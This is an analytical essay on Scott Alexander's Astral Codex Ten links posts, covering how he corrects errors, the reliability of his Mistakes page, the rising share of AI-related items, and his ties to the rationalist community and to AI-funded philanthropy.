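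In 2023 Alexander gave only a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion or climate change by 2028. In December 2025 Astral Codex Ten linked to polling figures from David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, which suggested that it already was, and Alexander wrote that he had failed the prediction.

This is too harsh. Things with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so it takes a batch of forecasts, rather than a single case, to tell whether 20% was the wrong number. Alexander makes the same argument in *Mistakes*, his public list of errors on Astral Codex Ten. He gave 60–40 odds that the drug fluvoxamine treated COVID, and later studies found that it didn't. He lists this as worth acknowledging but adds that giving such odds to a false claim isn't exactly a mistake.

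### How errors come to light

In the bracketed warning at the top of each links post, Alexander estimates that commenters find evidence that, on average, two or three of the links are wrong or misleading. He corrects these as he sees them and promises to highlight the important ones later, but can't guarantee that he will have caught them all by the time someone reads the post. An older Astral Codex Ten post, *Links For September*, has nearly the same warning but begins it with "Remember", which suggests that it was already familiar.

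April's issue had 76 items, so two or three errors would be about 3% to 4% of them. The two July posts had 40 items each and included the same estimate, which would be 5% to 7.5% of the items in each post. Alexander evidently doesn't recalculate the estimate for each post. Many items contain several links, so the error rate per link is lower than the rate per item.

More importantly, the figure includes only the errors that commenters catch, so it is a minimum. If they catch half, the true rate for an issue like April's is 5% to 8%. They are probably better at catching mistakes about subjects they know, such as computing, than about obscure history. The figure also mixes outright falsehoods with links that are merely misleading.

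Alexander sometimes asks for this help in advance. In July he linked to a finding that 56% of patients had kept their weight off, or lost more, two years after stopping drugs such as Ozempic. This contradicted other studies he had heard of and his own experience of taking such a drug, so he asked experts to comment.

When he accepts a correction, he usually adds it to the item in capitals or brackets. Astral Codex Ten's April issue included a claim that new computer science graduates were finding jobs at near-record rates even though AI was doing more and more programming. Alexander commented that the people who expected AI to complement programmers seemed to have been right this time. He added a note after a reader pointed out that the data came from 2024. The date undermines almost all of the item, because coding agents improved enormously after 2024. But he left his original comment in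 place, so readers have to work out for themselves how little of it still holds.

Alexander made a similar correction in Astral Codex Ten's December issue, which included a chart of how different college majors change students' politics. He was surprised that education degrees seemed to move people slightly to the right. He later added that he had misread the chart, which measured shifts relative to natural science students. Education students may have moved left, but less than natural science students did. He says this slightly changes the interpretation, but it removes the puzzle he had joked about.

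Some edits add news without correcting any mistake. In Astral Codex Ten's second July post, Alexander discusses complaints that Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, gives strange percentages. Pangram's chief executive had explained in a comment on the original criticism that the program divides text into chunks of about 300 words, which makes it unreliable on anything shorter. Alexander later credited a reader and added that a new version had allegedly fixed this.

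Alexander also uses AI to check links before he publishes them. In July he read an article arguing that Ithaca, Odysseus's home in Homer's poems, wasn't an island. He found it extremely convincing, then asked Claude to fact-check it and learned why it was "probably all balderdash". He linked to it anyway to practice remembering his limitations, and recommends that everyone have this experience as often as possible.

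It's a good exercise, and writers rarely publicize how easily an article fooled them. But he doesn't tell readers what Claude's objections were. Someone convinced by a well-written article could also be convinced by a well-written rebuttal, and without the objections, readers can't judge whether the article or the rebuttal deserved to convince him.

### The Mistakes page

Alexander's Mistakes page is for cases where he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and somebody convinced him of it. He says he keeps it partly to help people judge his credibility. It formally excludes spelling mistakes, failed predictions and errors in links posts.

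He doesn't stick to this rule. Entry 44 concerns the February 2022 links post, where he mocked the fact-checking site Snopes for "debunking" a claim that the Biden administration was distributing crack pipes to advance racial equity. Alexander thought the administration was in fact distributing the pipes. Commenters persuaded him that many people cared about the racial equity part, which was false, and that Snopes could reasonably debunk it.

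Entries 32 and 33 come from his coronavirus links in March 2020. In one post he had speculated that American health officials were playing down face masks to stop people hoarding them, but their policy had been the same for years. In another he had said confidently that quitting smoking would lower the risk of dying from COVID, and readers sent him tentative research suggesting the opposite. In entry 6 he retracts his mention of a "radar detector detector detector detector", which turned out to be a hoax, though the "radar detector detector detector" is apparently real.

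These exceptions make the page harder to use. A reader who finds five entries about links posts might think Alexander made only five serious mistakes in them, when he has promised not to list such mistakes at all. He also seems to have stopped updating the page, since its newest entry in November 2025 was from December 2023.

One critic doubts that the page tracks Alexander's mistakes accurately even where it tries to. In entry 56, Alexander withdraws an argument about women's sexuality that relied on measurements of genital arousal. He did so because a later study had supposedly found that women also respond to films of chimpanzees having sex, which would mean that the measurements don't track attraction. According to the critic, women's response to the chimpanzees was close to their response to nonsexual films and far below their response to sexual ones. If so, Alexander was wrong to retract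 the argument for that reason. The admirer of the page whom the critic was answering accepted this as a good example.

One bad entry doesn't discredit more than fifty others, but it isn't the only correction to go wrong. In entry 47 Alexander apologised for misdescribing the views of Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California. A year later he read Shellenberger's book, decided he had been right the first time, and withdrew the apology. The page lists only what Alexander has been persuaded he got wrong, so it can include false corrections and leave out real errors. For example, he acknowledges that commenters he trusts still think he has conceded too little about how badly he misjudged American drug regulators.

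### Who misses the corrections

Someone who returns to a links post after a few weeks will see the edits, but most readers have no reason to return. Substack emails each post to subscribers when it comes out, and later edits change the web page but not the emailed copy.

Podcast listeners can miss corrections. On Astral Codex Ten Podcast, one narrator reads the posts aloud, usually after a delay. The narrator may be able to include some early corrections, but the finished recording won't reflect later ones. The notes for the October 2025 links episode, which Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) dates to 23 November, repeat Alexander's promise to correct errors as he sees them, but a listener would have to visit the blog to find out whether he had.

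Other blogs can also spread an error by linking to it. In January 2016 Alexander wrote, citing the magazine *Mother Jones*, that abuse of the painkiller OxyContin killed three times as many people as homicide. The figure was for all fatal drug overdoses. He writes on the Astral Codex Ten Mistakes page that this wouldn't have been such a big deal if Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, hadn't linked to it.

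## What the choice of links shows about the rationalist community

Alexander's choice of links is one indication of what rationalists care about. The biggest change in more than a decade of links posts is how much of each one is about AI.

### How much of each issue is about AI

A simple rule is to count an item as about AI if it would lose its point without AI. A poem by Anthropic's Claude Fable that drops another vowel in each stanza counts, but an article about Homer's Ithaca doesn't, even though Alexander asked Claude to check it.

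The table applies this rule to six issues. The oldest are Slate Star Codex's *Links 2/15* and *Links 12/15* (both 2015), which don't number their items, so each paragraph counts as one. The next two are Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2023* and *Links For January 2025*. The two parts of July 2026 count as a single issue. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, depending on how borderline items are counted.

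| Issue | Items | About AI | Share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 39 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| December 2015 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| July 2023 | 32 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| January 2025 | 47 | 8 | 17% | 17–28% |
| April 2026 | 76 | 26 | 34% | 32–39% |
| July 2026 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 39–46% |

The table leaves out all five borderline items for January 2025: an obituary of a DeepMind researcher, a list of animal welfare victories that also mentions a conference on AI and animals, a passage about the childhood of Nvidia's chief executive, and two items that are mostly pictures. Of those for April 2026, it includes the dog's cancer vaccine and some investment advice about the AI boom. It leaves out three picture items and an item about a failed replication of a study on cities, though that item ends with a test of whether AI can do replications. Of those for July, it includes the AI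 leaders' letter on synthetic DNA but leaves out a list of overhyped technologies, an essay on decision theory, a ranking of billionaires by lives saved, and two picture items.

These choices don't affect the trend, since even the lowest figure for April 2026 is above the highest for January 2025. The figure for July 2023 is a little low because Alexander put that month's AI news into one item with three parts, but counting the parts separately would raise the share only to 9%. The closest thing to an AI item in either 2015 issue is a note that SpaceX had named its drone ships after the artificially intelligent spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

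Of July's 32 AI items, twelve are mainly about what AI can do or how fast it is improving. Seven are about policy and politics, and another seven are mostly for fun, such as a café in Stockholm whose AI manager ordered 3,000 nitrile gloves. Only three are about safety work. The other three cover secret AI companions, a documentary on AI consciousness, and the money that AI companies may give to charity.

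Three items on AI safety is surprisingly few for a writer and a community so worried about AI. One of the three is about a man who insists on extremely high standards in debates about AI but is running a bootcamp on AI risk for TikTok influencers. The count would be much higher if it included items in other categories that express the same worry. In two of the policy items, for example, Alexander welcomes Mitt Romney and Xi Jinping to the "#Resistance" for calling for AI safeguards.

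### The other subjects

Medicine and drug regulation appear throughout the lists, as one might expect from a psychiatrist. In December 2015, Alexander covered a trial of the diabetes drug metformin as a treatment for ageing. In January 2025, he reported an attempt to bring a variant of amisulpride to the United States. Patent problems had kept amisulpride, an antipsychotic widely used in Europe, off the American market. In April 2026, he pointed out that a new antidepressant costs about $1,000, while its two ingredients cost about $5 bought separately.

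The links posts cover genetics less than they used to. One item in December 2015 described a study finding that female birds, which have a mismatched pair of sex chromosomes as human males do, vary more than male birds. Another suggested that genes might explain part of the apparent harm from spanking. Genetics hardly appears in the April and July 2026 posts.

The links posts still regularly cover housing, religion and word origins. Astral Codex Ten's first July post reports that Berkeley, long famous for blocking new homes, was permitting them at ten times the rate of a decade earlier. Rents had fallen about 20% from their 2022 peak, but Alexander doubted there were enough new homes to explain this. The same post covers Uatsdin, a revived pagan religion that almost a third of people in North Ossetia identify with. The second July post explains that "near" and "next" began as "nigher" and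 "nighest", and the December 2025 post traces "magpie" to Maggie Pie.

Alexander also updates readers on his earlier posts and on recipients of ACX Grants, his programme of small grants for promising projects. In July one recipient, Aerolamp, came up in a dispute over whether filtering air or disinfecting it with ultraviolet light controls disease better.

### News for people who know each other

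Some items make sense only as community news. In December 2015, Alexander announced rationalist winter solstice celebrations in Boston and Seattle, asked what to do about the "moribund" LessWrong website, and linked to a debate among effective altruists over whether to earn money to give away or take a directly useful job. In July 2023, he linked to an interior decorating guide by a woman who had helped decorate the building where Berkeley's ACX meetups took place. In January 2025, he briefly noted the death of Max Chiswick, a professional poker player, effective altruist and ACX reader.

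Alexander also draws links from the community. Readers send him things, he follows many of the same writers as they do, and April's list had two "Best of Less Wrong" items. In July he used the list to encourage readers to apply for jobs at an alignment company. He was certain its approach would fail, but he imagined that many of the people in the world best qualified for the work read his blog.

This is good evidence that the lists come from inside the community. But the two 2015 issues suggest that the mix of subjects doesn't measure what the community cares about. By then, Yudkowsky had been warning for years about AI, the rationalists' most distinctive fear. *2015 News*, a summary of the year on the website of the pseudonymous researcher Gwern, named genetics and AI as two fields advancing so quickly that they "drowned out important news from other fields". Alexander's two issues included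 links about genetics but none about AI, though they are a small sample of the year's links.

### One man's list

Alexander chooses the links, and some plainly reflect his own taste rather than anything a survey of rationalists would predict. For at least eleven years he has been collecting examples of nominative determinism, the idea that people drift into work that suits their names. The February 2015 post included a food journalist called Philpott, and the January 2025 post included an article by Victor Mather about the odds of winning the lottery.

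AI also takes up more of everyone's news than it used to. In April Alexander linked to the political commentator Matt Yglesias, who complained that AI was giving him writer's block because nearly every question about medium-run policy turned into an argument about the future of AI. Alexander said he had the same problem. July's AI items included stories involving a pope, a former presidential candidate and the president of China, and a general-interest blogger with no ties to the rationalists could easily have picked them. A better test would compare Alexander's lists with those of someone outside the movement over the same months. If AI's share had risen just as fast in both, the rise would be weak evidence about rationalists in particular.

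The lists also leave out much of what Alexander writes about AI. Astral Codex Ten's index for early 2026 includes separate posts on the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, a protest for pausing AI, an old forecast of AI progress known as Bio Anchors, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He often puts forecasts in another series, "Mantic Monday". When he gives a subject its own post, he has less reason to include it in the next list, so a big AI story can lower the number of AI links.

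Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer close to the rationalists, shows how much this kind of sorting matters, because he keeps his weekly AI newsletter separate from a monthly roundup of most other things. In *Monthly Roundup #36*, Mowshowitz (2025) covered small nuclear reactors in Wales, the scoring of forecasts, and a proposal to pay for fusion reactors by turning mercury into gold. In *Monthly Roundup #45*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that every post since the previous roundup had been primarily about AI, counting one on a new charity platform called Lightcone Commons, yet someone who read only the roundups might think him less interested in AI than Alexander. He wanted to get back to housing, fertility, education and dating, partly because a writer needs breaks and partly to avoid being captured by his audience.

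Even Mowshowitz's separate AI series couldn't cover all the AI news. As of *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, he still had to write posts on two new models, and a commenter asked him to write fewer quick reactions to new models and relax more. Gwern instead includes AI in his newsletter's list of links, where it is the first heading in *April 2026 News* (2026). Alexander, Mowshowitz and Gwern all give AI a lot of space, which fits a shared community interest. But they also read and link to one another, so their choices aren't independent evidence of that interest.

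The most visible readers may not be typical of the rest, either. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) summarises answers from 5,975 people. Alexander had the impression from his comment section that readers wanted the harshest possible punishments for criminals, but 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. His summary doesn't report readers' views on AI, but the result on crime suggests that comments may be a poor guide to those views too. Since Alexander misjudged his own audience this badly after reading its comments for years, outsiders have reason to be very cautious about judging it from his links. The people who chose to answer the survey may also be unusually devoted readers, which would bias its results.

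### The AI money

The July item on philanthropy shows how Alexander's position inside the community affects his writing. OpenAI gave 26% of its equity to an associated foundation as part of a deal with the government that let it stop being entirely a nonprofit. Anthropic offers its employees extra equity if they promise to donate it. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of $40 billion a year for charity assumes the holders give away a tenth of this stock annually.

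Alexander doesn't explain why he chose a tenth. If the holders gave 5% a year, the minimum that American law generally requires of private foundations, the total would be $20 billion. He thinks the real figure could be higher than his estimate because the companies may keep growing.

He also treats it as a modest assumption that a quarter of the money will go to EA causes, which would be enough to triple their funding. But a quarter of $40 billion is $10 billion, which is all that Anthropic's employees would give in a year from their $100 billion. So either all of their donations would have to go to EA causes, or OpenAI's foundation would have to fund some too. Alexander calls the foundation mysterious, with little history to judge it by.

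He reports that many people in EA are afraid the money will bring fraud, weak applicants, projects that do more harm than good, and pressure to lower standards. Staff at leading AI companies told Jack Lewars, who wrote a guide to raising money from Anthropic's employees, that they were each getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. Jason Hausenloy proposes ten prizes of $1 billion each for solving important problems in AI safety. Funders would then only have to check whether somebody had solved a problem, instead of predicting who would. Prizes only help with problems whose solutions are easy to recognise, and researchers would still need money to live on while they worked.

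Alexander then turns to Lightcone Commons, which Mowshowitz had also written about. The platform will hire people to evaluate charities, and donors will give according to how much they trust each evaluator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to do this work, but after what looked like internal disagreements, Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, set up the platform as an alternative. Alexander expects it to win because Habryka seems to have the support of SFF's former biggest donors and pursues his projects with the intensity of Elon Musk.

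This useful information would be hard for an outside reporter to get. Alexander also offers to advise possible donors by email, though he warns that the platform mostly wants people giving at least $50,000. In a conflict-of-interest notice, he discloses that SFF has paid him for part-time grantmaking and that he might do similar work for either group, so readers can discount his praise if they want to.

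The notice doesn't cover the assumptions Alexander shares with his friends. OpenAI's foundation made an early $50 million grant to community nonprofits working with AI in services, the arts and the media, and he calls this an unpromising sign without giving an argument. Many effective altruists would agree that the money could do more good elsewhere, but someone who runs a community nonprofit would want to hear why.

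Alexander has an odder reason for optimism about Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder in charge of the foundation's AI Resilience Fund. He admits to knowing little about him, but Wikipedia lists Zaremba as a board member of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness and is one of Alexander's favourite organisations. Alexander calls this "an incredibly bullish sign" about Zaremba's personality, thought process and ethics. Board membership may be a reasonable hint of shared interests, but it is very weak evidence of whether someone will distribute a fortune wisely.

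### Ties outside the philanthropy item

Alexander has similar ties to the subjects of many other items. He helped write AI 2027. He also signed an open letter for a Qualia Research Institute campaign on treating cluster headaches with psychedelics, and said so when he linked to an article about it in April. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) list him on a panel of 14 "alignment researchers" whose answers they planned to compare with the wider community's.

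He often discloses these ties. When he praised the AI leaders' letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, he noted that one of his grant recipients was building some of the screening technology. The disclosure matters because such a law could help that project, though there are strong reasons to support screening anyway.

He is less consistent about disclosing his connection to *Asterisk*, a magazine with rationalist and effective altruist roots. According to Scene Wiki's *Asterisk*, an entry in the unofficial index of his blog, he described it in 2022 as an upcoming magazine "currently headquartered in my spare bedroom". He linked to its articles in January 2025, on the design of Twitter's fact-checking notes, and in July 2026, on the state of America's foreign AIDS programme. Neither item mentions the connection. The omission is small, and longtime readers may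 remember the connection, but newer subscribers would have no reason to suspect it.
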